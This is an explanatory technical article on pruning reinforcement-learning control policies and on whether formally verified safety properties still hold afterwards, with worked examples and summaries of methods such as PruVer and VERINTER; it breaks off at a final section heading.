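# Pruning neural network policies: whether verified safety properties survive, and how to prune so that they do

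## What pruning changes and what a safety proof covers

A neural network policy, or controller, is a function that maps the observed state of a system to an action. For example, it might map a cart's position and speed to a push, or a drone's attitude to four rotor thrusts. Engineers often train a policy by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, usually in a simulator, and adjusts the network's numerical parameters to collect more reward. Pruning removes some of those parameters from the trained network so that it needs less memory and computing time. Formal verification proves mathematically that a network, or the system it controls, satisfies a stated safety property for every state in some region, including states that were never tested.

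Pruning removes parameters from a network, so the result is a different network from the one the safety proof covers. Whether the safety property still holds depends on which parameters were removed and on the margin by which the original network satisfied it. For a small enough network, one can work this out by hand.

### Layers, weights and what pruning does to them

Much of the work on verifying controllers deals with fully connected ReLU networks. In the notation of Li and Li (2025), in *MUC-G4*, a method for verifying compressed networks, layer $k$ takes the vector $\hat{x}_{k-1}$ from the layer before it and computes

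$$x_k = W_k \hat{x}_{k-1} + b_k, \qquad \hat{x}_k = \max(0, x_k).$$

$W_k$ is a matrix of weights, $b_k$ is a vector of constants called biases, and each component of $x_k$ belongs to one neuron. The function $\max(0, x)$ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. The last layer usually omits the ReLU. Its output is either a command, such as a force, or one score per available action. If it outputs scores, the controller takes the action with the highest one.

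The ReLU makes the network piecewise linear. Without it, any stack of layers would collapse into a single linear map. Each neuron either passes its input on or outputs zero, and once you fix which neurons are on and which are off, the whole network reduces to one linear formula. This makes exact proofs possible, but they take a lot of computation because $n$ neurons allow up to $2^n$ on-off patterns.

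Pruning a weight means setting one entry of a $W_k$ to zero, which cuts the connection between two neurons. Unstructured pruning removes individual weights wherever they are. Structured pruning removes whole neurons, which deletes a row of one matrix and a column of the next and leaves a smaller network that is still dense. *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (Tasou, Mpakos and colleagues, 2025), a survey for performance engineers, reports that unstructured pruning usually loses less accuracy per removed weight, but the program then has to store the position of every surviving weight, and ordinary processors handle scattered data badly. In most of the survey's own measurements on graphics processors, sparse matrix routines reached no more than 3% of the hardware's peak speed. An intermediate form keeps, for example, exactly two of every four neighbouring weights, a pattern that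 some recent chips can exploit.

Whether pruning removes whole neurons or individual weights matters less for a safety proof than for speed. Removing a neuron has the same effect on the output as zeroing all its outgoing weights, so both kinds of pruning change the function by zeroing weights, either individually or in groups.

### Choosing the weights to remove

The crudest pruning rule removes weights at random. Researchers mostly use it as a baseline, though Ma, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that randomly removing weights once, before training, helps large reinforcement learning networks train. Pruning at that stage can't invalidate an earlier safety proof, because there is no trained network to verify yet. That risk comes with pruning after training, which is also the most common kind.

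Magnitude pruning removes the weights with the smallest absolute values first. It is cheap, and with some retraining afterwards it often does about as well as more elaborate methods. Its weakness is that a small weight can have a large effect. Second-order methods try to estimate that effect directly. Optimal Brain Damage, which Yann LeCun and colleagues published in 1989, expands the training loss around the trained weights and keeps only the diagonal of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, as *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) explains. At a minimum of the loss, deleting weight $w_q$ then raises the loss by roughly

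$$\tfrac{1}{2} H_{qq} w_q^2.$$

By this estimate, removing a weight of 0.1 in a direction with curvature 200 increases the loss by 1.0, while removing a weight of 1 with curvature 1 increases it by only 0.5, so the larger weight should be removed first. Optimal Brain Surgeon (1993) differs by using the full inverse Hessian and adjusting the remaining weights to compensate for the one it deletes, as *S$^3$* (2026) explains. The Hessian's size grows with the square of the number of weights, so current versions of both methods rely on approximations.

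None of these criteria measures safety. Magnitude depends only on the individual weight, and the second-order estimates are based on a loss averaged over training data. But a safety property fails if even one state in a region violates it, and that state may contribute almost nothing to the average.

### Why controllers get pruned and how people judge the result

Reinforcement learning tends to produce controllers that are too big for the hardware they need to run on. In *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control*, Cao, Curcio and colleagues (2026) note that typical training set-ups use hidden layers of up to 512 by 512 units, whereas their target microcontrollers have kilobytes of memory and milliwatts of power. One 512-by-512 weight matrix holds 262,144 numbers, which take up about a megabyte at four bytes each. The forty small policies they put on a 128 MHz microcontroller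 each occupied 0.5 to 7.5 kB and took 10 to 259 microseconds per evaluation.

Other robots face similar limits. In *Reinforcement Learning Based Prediction of PID Controller Gains for Quadrotor UAVs* (2025), the memory of a Pixhawk flight controller limited the network to 128 by 128 neurons. Time is also limited. A controller that runs at 100 Hz has ten milliseconds for each decision, and in *Control of Microrobots with Reinforcement Learning under On-Device Compute Constraints* (2025), the gait of a simulated four-legged robot got worse as the network ran less often. *SPAR* (2026) prunes much larger robot policies, which have billions of parameters and take in images and language, and then uses further reinforcement learning to recover lost task success.

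People also usually judge pruning by task success, or reward. In *The Impact of Quantization and Pruning on Deep Reinforcement Learning Models*, Lu, Alemi and Rawassizadeh (2024) took agents trained with five algorithms on five simulated locomotion and balance tasks and pruned them at levels from 5% to 70%. For each agent, they looked for the highest level at which it earned at least 90% of its original average return, the total reward over a run. They also measured memory, inference time and energy, but not safety.

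Their results were uneven. Several agents that had learned to stand up tolerated 70% pruning, but about 40% of all the agents tolerated no more than 5%, and one ant-like walker's average return fell from 1,564 to 263 at 5%. Memory use dropped by only about 1%, which weakens the case for pruning. *Neural Network Compression for Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2024) reports far larger savings on tasks of the same family, removing up to 98% of the weights in most of them "without the loss in quality". Lu and colleagues removed whole neurons, which may explain part of the gap. In both studies, though, quality means the score. *Online Training and Pruning of Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks* (2025) uses a similar standard of at least 95% of the baseline score with no more than half the parameters.

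A pruned policy can become less safe and still pass a threshold of this kind. Suppose a pruned agent crashes in one run out of twenty and earns nothing in that run, but behaves as before in the others. It keeps 95% of its average return and passes. If the reward never penalised crashes, its average return may not fall at all. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Safety-Oriented Pruning and Interpretation of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, give the example of a taxi policy that is rewarded for each passenger it delivers and so has no incentive to avoid collisions. They also point out that existing pruning methods lack a focus on safety, and the studies above support this.

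### The verification problem

Verification replaces the average with a statement about every input. Li and Li give the standard form. Take a network $f$, a condition $P$ on its input and a condition $Q$ on its output, and determine whether

$$\text{for all } x:\quad P(x) \Rightarrow Q(f(x)).$$

$P$ usually describes a region of states, such as "an obstacle is less than a metre ahead", and $Q$ describes acceptable outputs, such as "the brake score is the highest". A verifier typically searches for an $x$ that satisfies $P$ but for which the network's output violates $Q$. If it shows that no such $x$ exists, the property holds. If it finds one, that $x$ is a counterexample, a specific state in which the network's output is unacceptable. The verifier may also run out of time and return "unknown".

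*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines two qualities of a verifier. A verifier is sound if every property it reports as true is true, and complete if it reports every true property as true. Soundness is easy to achieve without completeness. Interval arithmetic, for example, computes a lower and an upper bound for each quantity in the network, layer by layer, and the true output always lies within the final bounds. But it does not track how quantities depend on each other. For ReLU(v) − ReLU(v), with v between 0 and 1, it gives a range from −1 to 1, although the answer is always zero. A verifier that relies only on such bounds will never call an unsafe network safe, but it will fail to prove that some safe networks are safe.

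Complete verifiers avoid this by splitting the problem into cases, for example by whether a given neuron is on or off. In the worst case, their number grows exponentially. The decision problem is NP-complete for the most popular kinds of network and property, and according to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), networks with more than a few million neurons remain a challenge in practice. Embedded controllers are much smaller. The largest networks that Cao and colleagues deployed have 64 hidden neurons.

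### One decision or a whole run

The form above covers a single evaluation of the network. A property of this kind is open-loop: it relates one input to one output and needs no model of the world. A closed-loop property concerns the whole run of the system while the policy controls it. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, illustrate both with a robot that steers by a laser range sensor. The open-loop version requires that the robot never choose "forward" when the sensor shows an obstacle straight ahead, even with some noise in the reading. The closed-loop version requires that no run from a given set of starting states ever reach a collision:

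$$\text{for all } s_0 \in X_0 \text{ and all } t \ge 0:\quad s_t \notin S_{\text{unsafe}}.$$

People mainly care about the closed-loop statement. It is much harder to prove because the verifier has to track how the policy interacts with the physics, and approximation errors accumulate from step to step. Open-loop safety doesn't guarantee closed-loop safety, since a policy can be robust at every step and still drift into an unsafe state over a long run.

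Proving a well-chosen open-loop property of a network is sometimes enough to show that the closed-loop system is safe. Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Vancomycert*, for a network that doses vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys at high concentrations. Let $c$ be the concentration in the blood when a dose is due and $C_{\text{safe}}$ the upper limit. Their open-loop property is that the dose the network chooses at $c$ adds at most $C_{\text{safe}} - c$ to the concentration when its effect peaks. If every dose satisfies this, and the doses are far enough apart for each to peak before the next, then in their model of the body the concentration never exceeds the limit, however long the treatment lasts. They proved this implication for an arbitrary dosing function in Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and used an automatic network verifier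 to prove the open-loop property for their particular network. Pruning that network would leave the Rocq proof valid, so only the open-loop property would need to be verified again.

Other closed-loop guarantees are weaker. Cao and colleagues test each policy on random simulated scenarios until they can state with 99% confidence that it breaks a safety constraint or falls short of its promised return in at most 1% of such scenarios. This guarantee applies only to the simulator. One type of quadrotor controller passed the check at every network size but crashed on the real drone. The researchers attributed this to a mismatch between the drone and the model on which part of the controller was based.

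### A proof belongs to one set of weights

The formal statement treats the weights as constants. Changing one of them turns $f$ into a different function $g$, about which nobody has proved anything yet. The proof no longer applies, but the property may or may not hold for the pruned network. Cao and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the problem when they write that compression after training "inherently invalidates the properties established for the uncompressed model". They give this as their reason for searching for small policies from the start instead of shrinking large ones.

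The obvious remedy is to run the verifier again. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) reports that complete verifiers had to start from scratch after even a slight modification, so developers kept relying on test accuracy. A second run may be manageable for one small controller, but repeated runs become a burden when an engineer wants to try fifty pruning levels or has hundreds of properties to check.

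A safety proof may not hold for the deployed program even if the weights are unchanged. Szász and colleagues point out that verifiers model the network using real-number arithmetic, while the deployed program rounds at every step. In single precision, for example, $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ evaluates to 0 instead of 1. They built networks whose behaviour depended on the precision or order of the operations, and every verifier they tested gave wrong assurances about them. These networks were deliberate attacks, and an ordinary controller is unlikely to behave this way, but pruning is a much larger change than a rounding error.

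### A braking policy that fails after one deletion

Take a vehicle that measures its distance $d$ to an obstacle and its own speed $v$, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Its policy computes

$$y = \text{ReLU}(v) + 0.1\,\text{ReLU}(1 - d) - 0.05$$

and brakes if $y$ is above 0. The safety property is that it always brakes when the obstacle is close: for all $d$ in [0, 0.2] and $v$ in [0, 1], $y > 0$.

Interval bounds are enough for a proof here. ReLU(v) lies between 0 and 1, and $1 - d$ lies between 0.8 and 1, so the middle term lies between 0.08 and 0.1. Adding the lower bounds gives $0 + 0.08 - 0.05 = 0.03$. So $y$ is at least 0.03 everywhere in the region, with the minimum at $v = 0$, $d = 0.2$, and the policy has the property.

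The network has four nonzero weights: 1 on the speed, −1 on the distance, and 1 and 0.1 in the output layer. The other two constants are biases, which are not pruned here. Magnitude pruning deletes the weight with the smallest absolute value, 0.1, leaving $y = \text{ReLU}(v) - 0.05$. At $v = 0$ the output is −0.05, so the vehicle no longer brakes and the property is false.

Random testing might well miss this failure. The pruned policy still brakes whenever $v$ is above 0.05, so for speeds drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 it acts correctly 95% of the time, and there is about a 60% chance that ten random tests would all pass. The failures are all in one corner of the region, where the vehicle is stationary or moving slowly towards an obstacle that is already close. A verifier would return a state from that corner as a counterexample.

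Deleting any one of the other three weights preserves the property. Deleting the −1 on the distance makes the output $v + 0.05$, which is never below 0.05. Deleting either of the weights of 1 on the path from the speed leaves $0.1\,\text{ReLU}(1 - d) - 0.05$, which is still at least 0.03 in the region. Magnitude pruning therefore removes the only one of the four weights whose deletion breaks the property. The example is built to show this, and real networks spread their computation over many more weights. But they can fail in the same way if a small weight is all that keeps the output high enough in the states that matter for safety.

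Compression can also be harmless. Rounding the weight 0.1 to 0.08 instead of deleting it gives a minimum of $0.08 \times 0.8 - 0.05 = 0.014$, so the vehicle still brakes in every state of the region.

### The margin rule

What separates the rounding from the deletion is how far the output moves compared with the room available. Call the smallest value of $y$ over the region the margin, $m$. Call the largest difference between the original output $f(x)$ and the compressed output $g(x)$ over the same region the output deviation, $\delta$. Then for every state in the region

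$$g(x) \ge f(x) - |f(x) - g(x)| \ge m - \delta,$$

so if $\delta$ is smaller than $m$, $g(x)$ stays above zero and the property carries over without a new proof. In the braking example $m$ is 0.03. Rounding to 0.08 moves the output by $0.02 \times (1 - d)$, at most 0.02, and the rule applies. Deleting the weight moves it by up to 0.1, and the rule gives no guarantee.

Many controllers compare scores instead of testing one number against zero, which halves the deviation allowed. Suppose "brake" scores 0.60 and "coast" 0.50, a gap of 0.10. If compression can move each score by 0.06, "brake" may drop to 0.54 while "coast" rises to 0.56, and the decision flips. If each score can move by at most 0.04, the gap stays at 0.02 or more. In general, the smallest gap in the region, or margin, must exceed twice the deviation of each score. This condition is symmetric, so the proof can be for either network.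 *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) states it as a theorem about pruning and verifies the pruned network, which is easier to handle. If that network's margin exceeds twice the deviation, the guarantee also holds for the original.

The bound on the deviation has to be proved over the whole region. The largest difference in a sample of states may be smaller than the true maximum, and the argument would then have the same gap as the original test, because neither covers the states that weren't sampled.

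The rule also gives no guarantee where the margin is zero, which could well be the case for the vancomycin controller. At $c = C_{\text{safe}}$ the only safe dose is zero, so if the network outputs exactly zero there, any increase, however small, breaks the property. One would then have to verify the pruned network again or add a fixed cut-off to its output.

The rule is sufficient but not necessary, because it compares the smallest margin with the largest deviation, even if the two occur in different states, and ignores the direction in which the output moves. Rounding the weight 0.1 down to 0.065 gives a deviation of 0.035, which is more than the margin, yet the output never falls below 0.002 and the vehicle always brakes. Deleting the output weight of 1 on the speed moves the output by as much as 1, over thirty times the margin, but the property still holds because the speed term only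 pushed the output towards braking and contributed nothing at the worst state. The deletion does change the policy elsewhere. At full speed and a distance of 1, the original brakes and the pruned version doesn't, but the property never covered that state. A pruned network that fails the margin test may therefore still be safe, and only a check of the pruned network itself can show whether it is.

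## A pruned cart-pole policy that keeps its reward and loses its safety

In *Safety Aware Neural Pruning for Deep Reinforcement Learning (Student Abstract)*, Gangopadhyay, Dasgupta and Dey (2023) pruned a policy as far as they could while keeping its reward acceptable. They then searched for runs in which it broke a safety limit, and restored some of the deleted weights to correct those runs. Their work shows that a pruned controller can earn an acceptable reward and still break its safety limits. It doesn't show pruning invalidating a proof, because nobody had verified the original policy. The same researchers later added formal verification to the procedure.

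They argue that penalizing safety violations in the reward doesn't solve the problem, because pruning can undo what the policy learned from the penalty.

### Pruning as far as the reward allows

The main experiment uses cart-pole, a standard simulated task in which a policy balances a pole hinged to a cart by pushing the cart left or right at each time step. The policy observes the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. It earns one point per step. In the classic version, a run lasts at most 200 steps, and the usual pass mark is an average of 195 points.

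The safety specification requires the cart to stay within 2.4 units of the centre, its momentum to stay between −2.0 and 2.0, and the pole not to lean too far. The simulated cart has a mass of 1, so the momentum limit is in effect a speed limit. The abstract gives the pole's required angle as "greater than 0.2" from the rest position. This must be a slip for "no greater than", since a policy can't keep the pole balanced if the pole is required to lean at all times.

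The stated goal is a sparse network that keeps a subset of the original weights at their original values. For every starting state, its run $\tau'$ should satisfy

$$R(\tau') \ge \delta \quad \text{and} \quad \tau' \models \varphi,$$

where $R$ is the total reward of the run, $\delta$ is the reward threshold, and the second condition means that the run meets the safety specification $\varphi$. In practice, Gangopadhyay and colleagues replaced the first condition with an average. They set the k% of weights with "minimum activation" to zero in one go, presumably meaning the connections that carry the weakest signals. Then they ran the pruned policy 100 times and lowered k until the average reward reached the threshold. On cart-pole the threshold was 195, and k came out at 95.

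An average score of 195 can include a few failed runs, but a dropped pole at least lowers the score. The simulator ends a run early if the cart leaves the track at 2.4 or the pole tilts more than 12 degrees (about 0.21 radians), so the safety limits on position and angle nearly match the conditions for losing reward. Exceeding the speed limit doesn't end a run, so a policy could do it in every run and still score 200.

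### Searching for violations

To find failures, they used Bayesian optimisation, a way of searching for the lowest value of a function that is slow to evaluate. Each evaluation here is a simulated run from a chosen starting state, and its result is a number that measures how close the run came to a violation. For the position limit, a suitable number is

$$\min_t \left(2.4 - |x_t|\right),$$

where $x_t$ is the cart's position at step $t$. A negative value means that the cart crossed the limit. After each run the optimiser updates a statistical model that predicts this number for starting states it hasn't tried, along with how uncertain each prediction is. It then picks a state where the prediction is low or very uncertain. Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta (2021), in *Counterexample Guided RL Policy Refinement Using Bayesian Optimization*, had already used this kind of search to find and correct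 failures in policies that nobody had pruned.

The search found 37 counterexamples in the cart-pole policy with 95% of its weights removed, but this number is hard to interpret as a measure of danger. The optimiser is designed to find failures, so 37 is not a failure rate. The abstract doesn't report how many violations involved each limit. It also gives no count for the original network, so some of the failures may have been there before pruning.

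### Finding the decisive mistake and restoring weights

The repair uses the original policy as a teacher, but only at selected states. For each failed run, the procedure works backwards from the final state, resetting the simulator to each state and running the original policy from there. It stops at the first state from which the original policy completes the run safely and with enough reward. Gangopadhyay and colleagues call this the recovery state, and it is the latest such state in the run.

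If the simulator has no randomness, the two policies must choose different actions at the recovery state. If they chose the same action, the next state would lie on the original policy's safe run, so the original could take over there too, and the recovery state would be one step later. Backtracking therefore finds the step at which the pruned policy took an action from which the original could no longer recover. That step is much more useful for repair than the step at which the pole crossed the limit.

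The procedure then compares the actions of the sparse policy, $a_s$, and the original, $a_{\text{opt}}$, at all $N$ distinct recovery states:

$$L = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i} \left(a_{s,i} - a_{\text{opt},i}\right)^2.$$

The procedure computes the gradient of this loss with respect to every weight in the sparse network, including the deleted ones. A large gradient at a deleted weight means a small change from zero would noticeably alter the disagreement. In each layer, the procedure restores the p% of weights with the largest gradients to their original values. If some of the failed runs still fail, it raises p and tries again.

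On cart-pole, the repair reduced the sparsity only from 95% to 94.6%. In the supplement to the 2021 work, Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta list networks with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. If the cart-pole network had the same shape, it had 4,480 weights, of which pruning left 224 and the repair restored about 18, which is very few for correcting 37 failures. The slightly larger network could avoid all the failures that the search had found, which suggests that the reward threshold was a poor guide to which weights to keep.

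The procedure can get stuck, however. Raising p far enough restores the whole original network, so the procedure can always correct the failures if the original is safe from the same starting states. A recovery state doesn't guarantee that safety, because it shows only that the original can take over partway through the run. If the original had run from the start, it might have taken a different path and failed elsewhere.

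The gradient can also miss useful weights. If pruning has removed two connections on the same path through the network, restoring either one alone may change nothing, so both can have a gradient of zero even if restoring them together would fix the failure. At 95% sparsity, there are probably many such paths.

### A repair can create a new failure

Correcting the 37 known failures doesn't show that there are no others. Gangopadhyay and colleagues claim safety only "with respect to failures uncovered through testing". Their five published steps end when the known failures disappear, without a new search of the repaired network. That search is necessary because restoring a weight also changes the policy in other states.

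A small example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the last layer of a cart-pole policy computes

$$y = -0.1 + 0.3\,h_1 - 0.5\,h_2$$

and the policy pushes right if $y$ is positive and left if it is negative. $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the outputs of two hidden neurons. In state A, $h_1$ is 1 and $h_2$ is 0, and the policy has to push right. In state B both are 1, and it has to push left. Pruning deletes the weights 0.3 and −0.5.

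| Network | State A (must push right) | State B (must push left) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.2, right | −0.3, left |
| Both weights deleted | −0.1, left: fails | −0.1, left |
| Only the 0.3 restored | 0.2, right | 0.2, right: fails |

A search of the pruned network finds the failure in state A. The gradient there is $2 \times (-0.1 - 0.2) \times 1 = -0.6$ for the first deleted weight and zero for the second, whose neuron is off. The repair therefore restores the 0.3, which corrects state A but breaks state B, where both the original and the pruned network were fine. In the original, the −0.5 counteracted the 0.3 in state B, which the gradient at state A does not show.

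A second search would probably find the failure in state B. The sensible procedure is to search again after every repair, keep the old counterexamples as tests and stop only when a fresh search finds nothing. Even then, the policy isn't proven safe, and it's hard to say how strong the evidence is. If 300 randomly drawn runs are all safe, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. A clean result from Bayesian optimisation doesn't justify the same claim, because the optimiser doesn't draw its runs at random.

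### How much pruning the other tasks allowed

Gangopadhyay and colleagues also tried two harder tasks. The refined network had 39.48% of its weights removed on Lunar Lander, in which the policy lands a small spacecraft, and 42.35% on Bipedal Walker, in which it controls a two-legged walking robot. The abstract doesn't give the reward thresholds or the number of counterexamples for either task, so it's unclear how much of the drop from 94.6% is due to the safety requirement.

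Later work by an overlapping group suggests that reward alone may explain much of it. Dey, Gangopadhyay and colleagues (2024) developed *MAGNets*, a method for replacing one large policy with several tiny networks, and also pruned ordinary policies for comparison. They deleted small weights for as long as the reward stayed roughly the same and didn't check safety. This removed 45% of the parameters on Lunar Lander and 30% on Bipedal Walker, close to what the safety-aware procedure achieved.

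On cart-pole, though, it removed only 10%. That version of the task was longer, with a maximum score of 500, and the pruned policy kept a perfect score. The policies and pruning rules may also have differed. Still, the share removed ranges from 10% to 94.6% on one of the simplest tasks in the field, so the cart-pole figure is a poor guide to how far another controller can be pruned.

### PruVer and guarantees over a few steps

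The abstract lists formal verification as future work, and the same three researchers took it up in PruVer, which they presented at the PRICAI conference later in 2023. PruVer also refines a pruned network repeatedly, but it uses a verifier during the refinement, and the final network has formal guarantees over short time horizons. Gross and Spieker, whose own method runs a model checker on the pruned policy, describe PruVer as pruning with a focus on reachability, meaning which states the system can reach.

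PruVer made the networks 40–60% smaller and 3 to 10 times faster. Removing 60% of the multiplications makes a network at most 2.5 times faster, so the rest of the speed-up presumably comes from how the compressed network runs on the hardware.

A reachability proof usually works with boxes of states instead of single states. The verifier starts with a box that contains all permitted starting states and bounds the actions the network can choose anywhere in it. It then applies the equations of motion to obtain a new box that contains every possible next state, and checks that this box doesn't overlap the unsafe region. If it repeats this for $T$ steps without finding an overlap, it has proved that no run from the starting box violates the limit within $T$ steps. In the example above, such a proof would have covered state B if B was reachable within the horizon. Restoring a weight can create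 new failures, but repeating the check after every repair accounts for them, because the final proof applies to the final weights.

How informative a guarantee over $T$ steps is depends on $T$ and on the starting states. In the usual cart-pole simulator, a step lasts 0.02 seconds. If the pole starts upright and at rest and the policy pushes the same way every time, the pole takes about nine steps to pass 0.2 radians. A five-step proof from that state would therefore hold for any policy, however badly pruned. The cart takes even longer to reach its position limit. At the maximum permitted speed of 2.0, it moves 0.04 per step, so it needs 60 steps to get from the centre to 2.4. A proof over a short horizon is informative only if the starting box includes states already close to the limits.

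One way to remove the time limit is to find a set of safe states that the system never leaves. If every step from a state in the set stays in the set, a proof about one step covers runs of any length that start there. Dey and colleagues note that engineers often design safety-critical systems around such sets, called inductive invariants. Finding one for a learned policy is difficult, and pruning may break it, because changing a single action at the edge of the set can take the system outside it.

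### What verification costs

Testing needs only a simulator that can run the policy, but a reachability proof also needs equations that describe the system, and its guarantee depends on how accurate those equations are. The calculation also has to keep the boxes small, which gets harder with every step.

In cart-pole, the verifier can fail to prove safety even when nothing is wrong with the policy. Near the upright position, one push changes the cart's speed by about 0.2. If a box contains some states in which the policy pushes left and others in which it pushes right, the verifier has to allow for both, and the range of possible speeds grows by about 0.4. After ten such steps, the range covers all permitted speeds, from −2.0 to 2.0, and the verifier can no longer prove safety, even if the real policy alternates between left and right and the cart hardly moves.

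The usual remedy is to split the boxes. Dey and colleagues did this for the Mountain Car task, which has only two state variables, the car's position and speed. They divided the states into 18 × 14 = 252 rectangles and used a verifier called Sherlock to compute which actions the policy could choose in each. A few rectangles still allowed several actions and needed further splitting. With about 15 divisions per variable, cart-pole's four variables would give roughly 50,000 boxes, and Lunar Lander's eight would give over 2.5 billion. A verifier can skip boxes that the system never reaches, but it has to repeat the rest of the work after every repair.

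Pruning individual weights doesn't necessarily make verification easier. Dey and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the available verification tools could rarely handle more than 300–400 neurons, and in their comparison the pruned policies had as many neurons as the originals. Newer tools handle much larger networks for open-loop properties, but a closed-loop proof has to bound the network's output again at every step.

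Another approach is to choose a network that is easy to verify. *Boosting Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning via Piece-Wise Linear Decision Neural Networks* (Tian et al., 2023) presents a type of policy network designed for this. Verification was up to 438 times faster than with ordinary networks and overestimated the reachable states much less. On one system with twelve state variables, it could cover up to seven times as many future steps.

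MAGNets trains several networks with at most 16 neurons each to imitate the internal signals of a large policy, and combines their outputs with a linear formula. The combined policies had about a ninth as many parameters on average and earned a similar reward on most tasks, though about 25% less on one. Two of them ran on an Arduino Uno, a very small microcontroller board, in about 1 to 3 milliseconds per decision, while the originals didn't fit into its memory. However, the Mountain Car check is open-loop. It establishes which actions are possible in each rectangle, but not that those actions keep the whole run safe.

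Another option, called shielding, is to leave the pruned network unchanged and correct its actions while it runs. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) list shielding and verification as the two main ways to obtain formal safety guarantees. A shield could block dangerous actions that the repair missed, but it needs extra memory and computing time, which pruning was meant to save.

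## Model checking a policy after every round of pruning

PruVer's proofs cover only a limited number of steps. If a system has finitely many states, a program can instead explore every state the pruned policy can reach and calculate the probability that a run becomes unsafe, however long it lasts. Gross and Spieker's 2024 method, VERINTER, calculates this probability before and after pruning to measure how deleting weights affects safety.

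### From a policy to a Markov chain

VERINTER needs a model of the system as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, and the probability $Tr(s,a)(s')$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. In the Taxi environment, for example, a taxi drives around a small grid, picking up passengers and dropping them off before its fuel runs out. A state records the taxi's position, the passenger's position and destination, the fuel level and the number of finished jobs. The randomness comes from new passengers, who each appear at one of several fixed places.

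The decision process leaves the choice of action open. A policy $\pi$ settles it, and then only chance remains:

$$P(s, s') = Tr(s, \pi(s))(s').$$

The result is the policy's induced Markov chain, a process in which the current state alone determines the probabilities of the next state.

VERINTER extends COOL-MC, an earlier tool that builds this chain step by step. COOL-MC starts in the initial state, runs the network to get an action, adds every state that action can lead to, and repeats this from each new state until no more appear. *COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) reports that one Taxi policy reaches only 252 of the full model's 8,576 states.

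COOL-MC runs the network on each state, so it doesn't have to analyze on-off patterns of neurons. The number of states matters most, and the size and type of the network matter much less than they do for the verifiers described earlier.

### Stating and calculating a requirement

Where chance plays a part, a safety requirement often has to allow a small probability of failure. Probabilistic computation tree logic, or PCTL, is a notation for such requirements. Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, uses this one for the taxi:

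$$P_{\ge 1}\big(\neg(\text{passenger} \wedge \text{fuel} < 4)\ \ U\ \ \text{jobs\_done} = 2\big).$$

In words, the formula means "With probability 1, the taxi finishes two jobs, and until then it never carries a passenger with less than 4 units of fuel." $U$ stands for "until" and requires the second part to happen eventually, so a taxi that never moves also violates the formula. Another common operator is $\Diamond$, which stands for "eventually". For example, $P_{\le 0.01}(\Diamond\,\text{collision})$ means the probability of ever colliding is at most 1%.

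A program called Storm, a probabilistic model checker, calculates these probabilities from the chain. A single state is enough to show how. Suppose a robot is on a wet bridge and can go slowly or fast. In each step at slow speed it gets across with probability 0.495, is still on the bridge with probability 0.5, and falls off with probability 0.005. At high speed it gets across with probability 0.9 and falls with probability 0.1. If the policy always goes slowly here, the probability $p$ of eventually falling satisfies

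$$p = 0.005 + 0.5\,p, \qquad \text{so } p = 0.01.$$

If it goes fast, $p$ is 0.1. The requirement $P_{\le 0.02}(\Diamond\,\text{fall})$ therefore holds for the slow policy and fails for the fast one. A larger chain gives one such equation per state, and Storm solves them together.

Gross and Spieker call the results exact, meaning they don't depend on a sample of runs. But Storm computes them numerically, so a small error remains. Gross allowed for it by setting each threshold 0.0001 below the best achievable probability.

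### What VERINTER found

VERINTER builds the chain for the trained policy, and Storm computes the probability $m$ of the event that the requirement concerns. VERINTER then sets the chosen weights to zero, builds the chain again from the initial state, and has Storm compute the new probability $\hat m$. It can't reuse the old chain, because the pruned policy may choose different actions and reach states that the original never visited. The difference between $m$ and $\hat m$ is the effect of the pruning on that requirement. This procedure works with any rule for choosing which weights to prune.

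Gross and Spieker trained policies in five environments and ran most of their tests on Taxi. They pruned the first layer either at random or by magnitude, removing the smallest weights first, and tracked the probabilities of three events. Magnitude pruning could remove more connections before the probabilities changed. They attribute this to random pruning soon removing an important connection. The result favours magnitude pruning, but it comes from one layer in one environment, and the braking example showed that a small weight can be the one that matters.

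They also pruned each layer separately and measured how likely the policy was to finish two jobs, and how likely it was to pick up a passenger and then visit the gas station. No layer was consistently the most critical, so the results don't support a general rule such as never pruning the first layer.

A third kind of pruning removes an input. Feature pruning deletes all the connections that lead out of one input neuron, so the network behaves as if that input were always zero. Gross and Spieker did this for one feature in each environment:

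| Environment | Requirement | Feature removed | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | finish two jobs | passenger's x-coordinate | 1 | 1 |
| Freeway | cross safely | one pixel | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Crazy Climber | no fall | one pixel | 0 | 0 |
| Avoidance | no collision in 100 steps | x-coordinate | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| Stock Market | no bankruptcy | selling price | 1 | 1 |

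In Avoidance, the agent has to dodge two moving obstacles on a grid. Without the x-coordinate, it can no longer tell which column it is in, and the probability of avoiding a collision fell from 0.68 to 0.25. The Taxi and Stock Market policies showed no drop. The Freeway policy dropped only from 0.99 to 0.98, but that would violate a requirement of at least 0.99.

Read literally, the Crazy Climber row means that the player always falls, but Gross and Spieker write that this policy avoids falls. The number may instead be the probability of a fall, in which case the policy was safe both before and after the pixel was removed. In their 2022 work on COOL-MC, Gross and colleagues computed the probability that a Crazy Climber game was over within 15 steps, and also got 0.

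Feature pruning does little to shrink a network. The Taxi policies in the 2022 work had 512 neurons per layer and more than half a million weights, so removing one input would delete about 0.1% of the weights. Feature pruning is more useful for finding out what a policy relies on, or which sensor a device could do without.

### Safety can fail and then return

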